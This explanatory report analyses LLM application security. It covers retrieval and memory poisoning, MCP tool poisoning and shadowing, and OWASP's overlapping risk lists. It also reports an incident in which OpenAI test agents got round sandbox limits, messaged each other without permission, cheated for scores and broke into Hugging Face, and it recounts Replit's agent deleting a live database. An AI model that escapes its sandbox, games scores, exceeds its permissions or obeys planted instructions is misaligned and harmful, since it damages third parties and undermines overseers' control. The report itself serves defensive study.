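A language model wrote $I$, a few sentences reporting that Cook had left Apple for OpenAI. $S$ was the question itself, since no other text would match the question more closely. An attacker can do this without access to the search step or the model that answers.

For each of 100 questions, researchers added five passages to a store of 2,681,468 texts taken from Wikipedia, to make the application give a false answer. With PaLM 2, a Google model, the application gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

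That figure comes from a test in which the application retrieved five passages per question, the same number that the attackers had planted, and about 96% of what it retrieved was malicious. The model usually had no true passage to compare with the false ones, so its reliance on them is unsurprising. A later attack, CorruptRAG, is more realistic because it plants only one text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that it still outperformed earlier attacks.

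Zou and colleagues distinguished their attack from prompt injection because their passages contain false information instead of instructions. They also tested a passage that instructed the model to give the false answer whenever someone asked the question. It succeeded on 62% of the questions, compared with 97% for false information. The application also retrieved the instructions less often, so this gap doesn't by itself show that false information works better on a model than instructions do. On another set of questions, where the application retrieved nearly all of the instructions, they succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 99% for false information.

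Other researchers classify these attacks differently. *RevPRAG* (2024), which looks for signs of poisoned retrieval in the model's internal activity, includes Greshake and colleagues' work on indirect prompt injection among attacks that corrupt retrieval. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, puts an attack on a RAG database under poisoning and backdoors, which it defines as manipulating training data, even though it describes the attack as "training-free".

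### Poisoned memory

An agent with long-term memory writes notes at the end of one session and reads them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such agents, describes this with two formulas:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$M_t$ is the agent's memory after session $t$. The process $U$ selects what to keep when it updates the previous memory with $\tau_t$, the record of the session, including tool outputs. When the user makes a new request, $x_t$, the search process $\rho$ finds the relevant notes, $c_t$, and adds them to the context. An attacker can plant text in the memory without direct access to it, because a web page or email that the agent reads becomes part of $\tau_t$, and $U$ may save some of it.

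The attack has to get through three steps. The agent must save something useful to the attacker, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an attack's three steps had success rates of 50%, 60% and 80%, the whole attack would succeed 24% of the time, but a paper that tested only the last step could report 80%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about one study that measured saving and later use separately. Getting the malicious text saved can also be difficult. According to *MemPoison* (2026), the software that extracts memories often discards crude attempts or splits a trigger and its instruction into separate notes.

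*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), one of the broader tests of memory poisoning, sorts the attacks into six classes and runs them on two agents in its benchmark, MPBench. The attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory freely. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, and the agents retrieved notes without checking where they came from. An average over six classes and two agents is a poor guide to the danger of any particular attack, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to one badly built product.

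The access an attacker needs varies widely. According to the survey, AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's store, and it succeeds more than 80% of the time when under 0.1% of the entries are poisoned. Another attack, MINJA, needs only ordinary queries to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a third, Zombie Agents, in which an agent searching the web saves instructions from a malicious page. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most known cases come from researchers rather than criminals.

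### One sentence in three places

Suppose a fraudster plans to send Dana's firm fake invoices in the name of a real supplier, Harrow Fasteners. He wants her assistant to treat this sentence as true: "Invoices from Harrow Fasteners do not need a second approval."

He could post it on the web and hope that an AI company trains a model on it. One copy would almost certainly have no effect, since 100 documents weren't enough even to make a model produce gibberish. If he somehow published enough copies and it worked, every application built on that model might repeat the claim, including ones at firms that have never dealt with Harrow.

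He could instead get the sentence into the firm's document store, perhaps in an attachment that somebody files. One copy might be enough, and it would take effect the next time Dana asked about a Harrow invoice. Or he could put it in an email. The assistant would summarise the email, save a note that Harrow is exempt from second approval, and read the note a month later when the first fake invoice arrived.

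| | Trained on | Retrieved | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | As long as anyone uses the model, though more training may weaken it | As long as the document is in the store | Until someone deletes the note or it expires |
| What an investigator can find | Changed behaviour, but no text to read inside the model | The original sentence, often with a date and an author | A note, perhaps in different words |
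| How to remove it | Retrain without the text, or train further and test again | Delete the document and its entries in the search index | Delete the note and any others based on it |
| Who can remove it | Usually only the model's developer | The firm | The firm, if the product lets it see the notes |

Poisoning is hardest to detect when it happens in training. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, and many of the planted documents read like routine technical notes. The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have passed any inspection that looked at one example at a time, because nothing in them was wrong. Further training doesn't reliably remove the poisoning either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stayed highly active after more fine-tuning on other data.

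People can read a poisoned document, but they have to know that it's false. Zou and colleagues tried filtering out passages with unusual wording and rephrasing the questions, but neither was enough. Memory poses a different problem because the software that writes memories may summarise, compress or reword what it reads, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Searching the notes for the fraudster's exact sentence could therefore find nothing, and deleting his email would leave the note in place. Kasabji told IT Pro that systems should record where each memory came from and when, and let unverified ones expire.

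He also distinguishes the two attacks by how long their effects last. The effect of prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while a poisoned memory comes back weeks later. This distinction is useful to someone responding to an incident, because it gives them a reason to check the notes, but it doesn't work as a definition. An instruction hidden in a stored document can affect a new conversation every time the application retrieves it, and most people would still call that indirect prompt injection.

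Asking whether the text is a fact or an instruction doesn't settle the matter either. The sentence about Harrow is grammatically a statement, but an assistant that can approve payments may treat it as permission. Hu and colleagues relied on the same ambiguity. Their most effective documents stated, as if it were ordinary technical knowledge, that a certain path or string called for a certain command. The documents never showed an agent obeying the trigger, but the agent later acted on what they stated.

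The overlap is easier to handle if the two terms describe different things. Poisoning describes where the attacker puts the text, namely somewhere the system will learn from or consult later. Injection describes what the text does when it reaches the model, which is to act as an instruction. An attack can then be either or both:

- If Dana opens the email and the assistant obeys an instruction in it without saving anything, it is injection alone.
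- If the document store contains only the false statement and the assistant reports it as fact, it is poisoning alone, except under OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection.
- If the stored document orders the assistant to skip the second approval, it is both.
- If the email contains an instruction to save the note, it is injection in the first session and poisoning from then on.

When a backdoor's trigger is a file path in the user's own request, the attacker adds nothing after training, so the attack is only poisoning. If the trigger is instead a row of punctuation on a web page, Hu and colleagues compare the way it reaches the model to a prompt injection, and OWASP's definition of prompt injection would cover it. Liu and colleagues' definition wouldn't, because punctuation isn't an instruction and they assume nobody has tampered with the model.

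### What the new name covers

In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP renamed "training data poisoning" to "data and model poisoning". Adding "model" makes sense for cases like SilentCall, where the attacker trains and publishes the model and the victim never sees the data. SilentCall also fits the supply chain entry, which includes the poisoning of third-party models, according to SC Media's description of the 2026 edition.

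Dropping "training" is more confusing, because the name now seems to cover poisoned document stores and memories too. SC Media reports that a separate entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers the technology behind RAG, AI memory and semantic search, including attacks that poison retrieval results. The fraudster's sentence would then count as data and model poisoning if a model trained on it, but as a vector and embedding weakness if the assistant retrieved or remembered it. An analyst who went by the names alone would file all three cases under poisoning.

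The heading that poisoning is listed under affects who acts on it. Dana's firm buys its model, so it could reasonably read an entry about poisoned training data and pass the problem to its supplier, even though only the firm can check what is in its document store.

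## Excessive agency and the separate list for agents

The false note about Harrow Fasteners does far more damage if Dana's assistant can pay invoices than if it can only read them, and the developer decides whether it can pay them. OWASP calls giving a model too much power "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

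### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which can occur together. Suppose Dana's assistant is meant to read her mail, look up invoices and draft replies.

The assistant has excessive functionality if its tools can do things that its job doesn't require. Developers often use a ready-made mail connector, and one that can read messages can probably send and delete them too. OWASP also counts a tool that the developer tried out, replaced and forgot to disconnect.

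An LLM application has excessive permissions if the accounts its tools use can do too much. For example, an invoice lookup tool may only let the model search for invoices, but log in to the accounting system as a user who can change suppliers' bank details. The model can't request such a change through the search, but an attacker might be able to make one by exploiting a bug in the tool.

An LLM application has excessive autonomy if it can take serious actions without anyone's approval. Dana's assistant would have this problem if the developer removed the "send" button and let the model send replies itself.

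OWASP's example is an assistant that only has to summarise incoming mail. An attacker's email gets it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could have prevented the leak by fixing any one of the three causes: choosing a connector that only reads mail, logging in with read-only access, or making the user press "send".

Dana's leak is harder to classify. She did press "send", and the assistant used no function beyond the drafting it was there to do. Only its permissions look excessive, since it could open every supplier's contracts while answering one supplier. But "excessive" means more than the task needs, and a general-purpose assistant has no fixed task. Dana may want it to compare two suppliers tomorrow.

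Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that the category deserves its high rank. He told ReversingLabs, a security company, that a system can't find and repair its own security flaws without considerable freedom to act, so restricting it may leave an organisation less secure. That is a good argument against cutting permissions out of habit. It is consistent with OWASP's definition, because the freedom those repairs need isn't excessive, but it shows that applying the definition depends heavily on who decides what a task needs.

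### A weakness that exists before any attack

Excessive agency is a flaw in how the developer built the application. It exists from the day the application goes live, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the tools the model has with the tools its job requires. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, attributes the problem to what a model "has been handed", such as tools and credentials.

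OWASP's definition covers damage caused by an ordinary mistake as well as by an attack. It would apply if Dana's assistant wrongly decided that two invoices were duplicates and deleted one. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, is narrower. It describes a model whose broad permissions allow someone to trick it into harmful actions. A developer who took that wording literally might not count the deleted invoice, because nobody tricked the assistant. Google still recommends much the same remedies as OWASP.

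The 2023 version of the entry, *LLM08*, already gave the same three causes and named a malicious plugin as one possible trigger. Two examples in the 2025 entry would also have fit under the old heading of insecure plugin design. In one, a tool for reading a user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's files. In the other, a plugin meant to run one particular shell command fails to block other commands.

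The second example fits excessive agency less well. The developer meant to allow one command and made a programming error, rather than knowingly connecting a tool that was too powerful. OWASP puts both under excessive functionality, so a developer can't tell from the label whether to repair a tool or remove it.

### Tools that strangers write

MCP made it much easier to connect an application to tools that other people wrote. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe thousands of community-contributed servers and several registries where people can find them.

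In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* demonstrated what the company called a "tool poisoning attack". Its researchers wrote an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read a file of credentials and a private encryption key, and pass both to the tool as an extra input. The agent did so, sending the secrets to whoever ran the server.

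Cursor asked the user to approve the call, so the agent wasn't acting entirely on its own. But the approval window didn't show the full input, even in its extended form, so the user couldn't see the key in it. Approval limits a model's autonomy only if the user can see what they are approving.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The attack resembles split-view poisoning of image datasets, and the remedy is similar. The client can store a hash of the approved description and refuse to use the tool if the description changes.

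In a second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to both their own server and a trusted server that sent email. The description of their adding tool included an instruction about the trusted email tool, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The agent didn't have to call the adding tool for this to happen. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

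Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, classifies tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection. Tool poisoning is also a supply chain problem. Excessive agency fits less well, because the danger in the second experiment came from putting two tools' descriptions in the same context. One tool could send email and the other could add numbers, so a reviewer who checked each tool against its job would have found nothing excessive.

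Agent skills create a similar problem. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill is harder to recognise than a malicious tool description, because a skill is meant to give the agent instructions, while a tool description only has to explain what the tool does.

### What scans of servers and skills found

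Ox Security, which sells software supply chain security, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, drawn from the ordinary package registries npm and PyPI and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs during installation or loading. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

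Ox's percentages cover only flagged items, so they describe the kinds of problems it found but not how common those problems are. If a scanner flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, 22% of the flagged ones would be 22 servers, or 0.22% of the total. Snyk, another security company, scanned nearly 4,000 skills and found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of all of them and a flaw of any severity in 36.82%. The larger figure includes skills that handle passwords carelessly, so it isn't a count of malicious skills.

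Ox also found that 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out. If this is also a share of flagged skills, at least 18% of flagged skills had such instructions but were not counted as prompt injection or tool poisoning. That may be because sending data out is sometimes legitimate. A skill that publishes a weekly report has to tell the agent to send data somewhere, and whether that is an attack depends on where the data goes and what the user agreed to. The same difficulty arises when a user asks an agent to follow a README.

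Other figures in the study suggest that a hash of an approved description would catch only some malicious servers. Ox reported that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, so a client that stored a hash of that version would treat the malicious version as the approved one. The study also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's computers, where the publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description.

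Registries don't necessarily catch these servers first. OX Security says that nine of the eleven MCP marketplaces it tried accepted a malicious server without review. The company benefits from alarming findings, but others could check this one by submitting a server themselves.

### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine agent security in more depth. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The first entry had two names from the start, "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in OWASP's press release and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the list itself.

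The examples below come from Sotiropoulos and colleagues. The descriptions also draw on summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). The last column is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

| Agentic entry | What it covers | OWASP's example | Closest entry in the 2026 LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do | EchoLeak | Prompt injection |
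| 2 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Excessive agency |
| 3 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent misuses or leaks credentials | None named | Excessive agency |
| 4 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Attackers compromise tools, prompts or other components | An exploit involving GitHub and MCP | Supply chain |
| 5 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an early agent | Improper output handling |
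| 6 Memory and context poisoning | Planted text changes later behaviour | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini | Data and model poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 7 Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages misdirect other agents | None named | None |
| 8 Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None named | None |
| 9 Human-agent trust exploitation | Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None named | Misinformation |
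| 10 Rogue agents | Agents act on their own against their original purpose | Replit, a coding agent | None |

Seven of the ten entries are closely related to entries in the LLM list. The other three concern groups of agents or an agent's own conduct, which had little relevance to a list about a single model inside an application.

Some of the examples could have gone in other categories. EchoLeak is OWASP's example of goal hijacking in an agent, although Copilot leaked the data without calling a tool. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the Amazon Q incident as the compromise of an assistant with more than 950,000 installations, which sounds as much like a supply chain problem as tool misuse.

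### A chatbot with one tool

The leaders of the LLM list explained in 2026 how the two lists divide the subject. Help Net Security quotes them as saying that a risk moves to the agentic list once the model "becomes an actor", with tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. The rule does not specify whether a model needs all three or only one.

Suppose Dana's firm sells spare parts through a website with a chatbot. The chatbot answers questions using RAG over product manuals and customer reviews. It can also affect another system through its one tool, which refunds orders, but it keeps no memory of a conversation after the customer leaves.

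If a model needs all three features to count as an actor, the chatbot stays on the LLM list. But an agent that can delete a company's files also stays there if it keeps no notes between sessions, even though almost everyone would call it an actor.

If one feature is enough, the chatbot moves to the agentic list, but so does nearly every case of excessive agency. A model can't have excessive agency unless it can do something, so the third entry on the LLM list would be almost empty. A small design change could also move an application between lists. The application currently searches the manuals automatically. If the developer made the search a tool for the model to call, even a chatbot with no refund tool would become an actor, though it could still only answer questions.

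The rule makes more sense as advice to consult the second list as well. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list when the model itself acts as an agent, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says the two lists are meant to be used together. Using both avoids having to decide which list applies, but it means that one event can fall under both.

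Suppose a fraudster posts a product review containing a hidden instruction to grant any refund a customer asks for. He then asks the chatbot about the product and requests a refund for an order he has no right to return. The chatbot retrieves the review and pays him.

| What happened | Entry in the LLM list | Entry in the agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| The model followed an instruction in a review | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
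| The review was waiting in the document store | Data and model poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
| The refund tool worked without anyone's approval | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| The tool's account could refund any order | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |

Published examples overlap in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. OWASP uses nearly the same example, with an email assistant, to illustrate excessive agency.

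The duplication matters little to developers, because the remedies are mostly the same. Aikido, a security vendor, summarises the principle behind the agentic list as "least agency", or granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The LLM list gives much the same advice about excessive agency. The overlap is more of a problem for people counting incidents, since the fraudulent refund could appear once or several times in a total that combines the two lists.

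The number of lists is also growing. Cycode mentions an OWASP Top 10 for MCP, and Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports that OWASP had published another for agent skills by 27 April 2026. An analyst could now reasonably look for a poisoned tool description on three OWASP lists.

### An intrusion with no outside attacker

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

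OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or contact agents working on other tasks, but they could install software through an internal service that did have internet access. They found ways to send requests through that service and use it to leave messages for one another. When agents got stuck, they looked for answers on outside systems, and some broke into Hugging Face.

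Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents continued the intrusion after they already had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

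METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the central point that the agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the first messages between agents to a training run in May, so the explanation of how the behaviour began rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

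Whether there was an outside attacker depends on whose system is meant. Hugging Face plainly had one, even if its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OWASP's lists are mainly for people who build and run applications, and no outsider was involved on OpenAI's side.

Excessive agency covers the first part of the incident. OpenAI gave isolated agents access to a service that could reach the internet, which was more than they needed to install approved software, and OWASP's definition applies regardless of why the models misbehaved. The category fits the later steps less well because its three causes all concern power that a developer has granted. OpenAI never gave the agents administrator rights or credentials for Hugging Face. The agents obtained those by exploiting flaws and using credentials that other people had exposed.

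The incident counts as prompt injection only under a broad definition. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. If that message changed what the first agent did, it was prompt injection under OWASP's 2025 wording. Definitions that require an attacker don't fit well, because it would be odd to call the second agent an attacker when both were taking the same test for the same company. OWASP's agentic entry on communication between agents doesn't quite match either, because OWASP illustrates it with fake messages. These messages were genuine, and the problem was that the agents could exchange them at all.

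"Rogue agents" is the closest label, but whether it fits depends on whose description is used. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the entry as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, none of which requires an outsider. Tenable instead summarises it as "compromised" agents that behave this way. Nobody had compromised OpenAI's agents, or Replit's when it deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, so Tenable's summary would exclude the Replit incident, which OWASP itself chose as its example.

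The label is also very little help in deciding what to repair. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Cutting off the message board would help with the last two but not with the cheating, which OpenAI found had increased during one training run before further training reinforced it.

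METR has called for investigations to establish whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Neither OWASP list has an entry for a fault that a developer accidentally introduces through its own training. The closest is data and model poisoning, but OWASP defines that as the manipulation of data, and nobody had manipulated OpenAI's data.

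## Votes, incident records and what is accepted as a vulnerability

OWASP ranked earlier editions of its list by practitioners' votes alone. In 2026 it also started using incident counts, although an incident that fits several categories is hard to count. The project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of those records, 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to affect the ranking.

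Votes kept three-quarters of the weight, and incidents got the other quarter. Help Net Security quotes the leaders calling the list "a consensus product" that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents disagreed widely, without causing an overhaul of the list based on imperfect data.

Many of these records describe incidents only in a loose sense. Vulnerability databases list flaws even if nobody has ever attacked them, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had exploited. Databases of harm record events that happened, including some where the software had no flaw that anyone could fix. A count that combines both kinds of record gives a flaw in a product with millions of users the same weight as one chatbot's false answer to one customer.

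The other 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, had too little detail to sort, and they may differ from the rest. A classifier given a record as short as Microsoft's for the second Copilot flaw has to leave it out or sort it by the harm described. Either way, if prompt injection caused the flaw, it won't be counted as a prompt injection.

### How a quarter of the weight can move an entry

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incident records alone. OWASP must therefore have sorted those records into at least eleven categories.

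The simplest way to combine the two rankings would be a weighted average of each entry's two ranks, where a lower score is better. Prompt injection's score would be at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti describes it as the only entry on which votes and incidents fully agree. If it ranked second on both, its score of 2 would put it at the top of the list. With those ranks, prompt injection could have stayed first only if incidents had less than a tenth of the weight.

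Sensitive information disclosure might have ranked lower on both measures, but it would have had to rank fourth or worse to finish behind prompt injection. Some other entry would then have come second in the vote and would have had to rank ninth or worse by incidents. This is possible but unlikely, so OWASP probably combined something other than plain ranks.

Averaging scores would fit better. Suppose every entry has a vote score, $v$, and an incident score, $c$, both between 0 and 1, where higher is worse for security. Prompt injection ($P$) stays ahead of sensitive information disclosure ($S$) if

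$$0.75\,(v_P - v_S) > 0.25\,(c_S - c_P)$$

Prompt injection outscores another entry only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. With invented scores of 1.00 for votes and 0.05 for incidents, prompt injection would total about 0.76. Sensitive information disclosure, with 0.70 and 0.90, would total 0.75. Under this method, a very large lead in the vote can make up for a very low incident count. If OWASP averages ranks instead, the size of the lead doesn't help, because first place is worth the same whether an entry wins by one vote or by hundreds.

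Reviewers' descriptions of misinformation also suggest that OWASP compared scores rather than ranks. Invicti and Respan, a company that sells testing software for agents, both say misinformation has the widest gap between votes and incidents. But prompt injection's two ranks are at least ten places apart. For misinformation's ranks to be further apart, voters would have to rank it twelfth or lower, too low to make the list on votes alone.

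It is also unclear whether the leaders adjusted the result. ReversingLabs reports that the 75–25 balance determined every final rank. Invicti says that prompt injection kept first place mainly because of what OWASP calls the "defense effect", the idea that its incident count is low because companies work so hard to stop it. If a formula set every rank, that effect could explain the low count but could not have changed the order. If Invicti is right, someone overrode the incident data in one of the two places where it differed most from the votes.

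Accounts of where the votes and incident data agree are also inconsistent. Invicti writes that they fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure, but later in the same article says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which backs the project, makes the same claim about excessive agency in OWASP's press release. Perhaps the two ranks match for sensitive information disclosure, while both measures support excessive agency's rise to third. But OWASP had no incident ranking in 2025, so the incident data can support excessive agency's current position but not its rise of three places.

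### The defence effect

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the missing prompt injections: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The public count therefore understates the risk. Advait Patel, an engineer who created a security tool for OWASP, went further and told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working.

The defence effect is a reasonable idea, because low numbers can mean that prevention worked, as they do with smallpox and vaccination. But it is hard to reconcile with other things that OWASP and its leaders have said. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, OWASP begins its own advice on prompt injection by admitting that no reliable way to prevent it exists. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models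 are learning to detect them. If both are right, defences at the model can't be stopping most serious attempts.

A company can also limit what the model can reach, which reduces the damage even if the injection succeeds. Dana's assistant could follow every hidden instruction it read and still leak nothing if it could open only one supplier's file at a time. Excessive agency ranks high by incidents as well as votes, which suggests that many companies haven't set such limits, since incidents would be rare if they had.

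The argument also works better for attacks than for flaws, because hard work on defence should reduce successful attacks but usually increases the number of flaws people find. A team that spends a month trying to trick its own assistant will find more ways to do it than a team that never tries. If it reports them, the vulnerability databases grow. Much of OWASP's data comes from those databases, so in that part, more work on defence could have raised the count for prompt injection.

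### Other reasons for a low count

An attack has to get through several stages before it adds one to the count of prompt injections:

$$R = A \times s \times d \times e \times \ell$$

$R$ is the number of recorded prompt injections and $A$ is the number of attempts. Of those attempts, $s$ is the share that succeed. Someone notices and reports a share $d$ of the successes, a database accepts a share $e$ of the reports, and analysts file a share $\ell$ of the accepted reports under prompt injection. The defence effect is the claim that $s$ is small. A low $R$ alone can't support it, because a small value anywhere in the formula has the same result. With invented numbers, three very different situations all produce 50 records:

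| | Strong defences | Few attackers | Poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 25,000 | 500 | 25,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Share that someone reports | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Share that a database accepts | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Share filed under prompt injection | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 250 | 250 | 12,500 |
| Recorded prompt injections | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The public count is the same in the first and last columns, even though successful attacks are 50 times as common in the last.

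Victims probably often don't notice a prompt injection, because a successful one can look like an ordinary answer, whereas a server break-in may leave unusual logins or missing files. Dana sent the rival's prices herself in a friendly email, and the supplier who received them has no reason to complain. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention it.

Companies can also fix a problem without telling anyone. Most people use large models through a service that runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can change a filter overnight without customers installing anything. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak this way and then published a record of it. If Microsoft had said nothing and Aim Labs had agreed to keep quiet, there would be no public record.

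Vulnerability databases suit some flaws better than others. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 document cites CVE-2025-64513 in Milvus, which stores embeddings, and CVE-2025-69286 in RAGFlow, which developers use to build RAG systems. Both have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and both are conventional failures to verify who is making a request. They are easy to register because each belongs to a named product and a programmer can correct the faulty check. A model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources does not come from a faulty line of code. A flaw in the chatbot that Dana's firm built for its own website would also be unlikely to get a public record, because other firms don't install that chatbot.

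Labels can also hide prompt injections. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single category, they could easily have filed EchoLeak under information disclosure, the harm named in Microsoft's title for it. Sensitive information disclosure is also a very wide category in 2026. Respan reports that it covers data leaked through tool calls, logs, a model's written reasoning and the timing of its responses. An injection that steals data in any of these ways fits both that category and prompt injection, and the harm is usually better documented than the injection.

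A category's breadth affects its rank even when every record is labeled correctly. Suppose one category has 600 records and three others have 250 each. The largest ranks first, but if OWASP split it into three equal parts, each would have 200 records and rank below the other three, even though the records were the same. In 2026, OWASP put attacks through images, swapped model files and insecure code from coding assistants into existing entries instead of creating new ones because, in Respan's paraphrase, thin new categories would have splintered the list for no gain. This makes the list easier to use, but the counts then partly reflect how OWASP drew the category boundaries.

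Voters may also have been thinking of how bad one prompt injection attack could be, or how many more there will be when agents have more access, neither of which last year's incident count would show. Patel described the vote as a record of what practitioners worry about, and the incident data as a record of what has caused harm. On this view, the voters could be right even if the low count is accurate.

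### Evidence of criminal use

OWASP's explanation gives too little attention to the possibility that few criminals bother with prompt injection. Stolen passwords and unpatched servers still work, and criminals who can use them don't need to write instructions for a model. Researchers created most of the attacks described so far, including EchoLeak, the poisoned tool descriptions and Rehberger's web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* did find injections on the public web, but a planted instruction is only an attempt, and it may have been there for months without any agent reading it.

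Criminals use language models, but that is different from exploiting a vulnerability in an LLM application. In early 2026 OWASP published a round-up of eight incidents, including a breach of Mexican government agencies. From late December 2025 into January, the attackers used Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. They exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, according to a second-hand account on the website Claw Times. OWASP filed the breach under excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure in its LLM list, and under tool misuse in its agentic list.

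These labels are odd for a list about securing LLM applications. The attackers used a capable assistant against government agencies, and nothing in the account suggests that the systems they broke into contained a language model. "Excessive agency" could mean that Anthropic's model was able to do too much for a stranger, but the agencies didn't run the assistant, so they couldn't have prevented the breach by reducing its permissions. "Sensitive information disclosure" describes the harm accurately, but it would also describe almost any other data breach.

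If OWASP's classifiers treat similar cases the same way, crimes committed with a model will add to the totals for excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, the two entries on which the votes and incident records are supposed to agree. Some of that agreement could then come from incidents the voters weren't thinking of.

### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the low count predicts something that a researcher could look for.

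| If the main reason is | A researcher should find |
|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many blocked attempts in companies' logs, and many more successes at companies with weak defences |
| Few attackers | Few attempts anywhere, including at companies with weak defences |
| Attacks that nobody notices | Successful injections in old emails and chat logs that nobody had reported |
| Silent fixes | Many more injection flaws in vendors' private repair lists than in public databases |
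| Labels that follow the harm | Injection as the first cause of many records under other headings |

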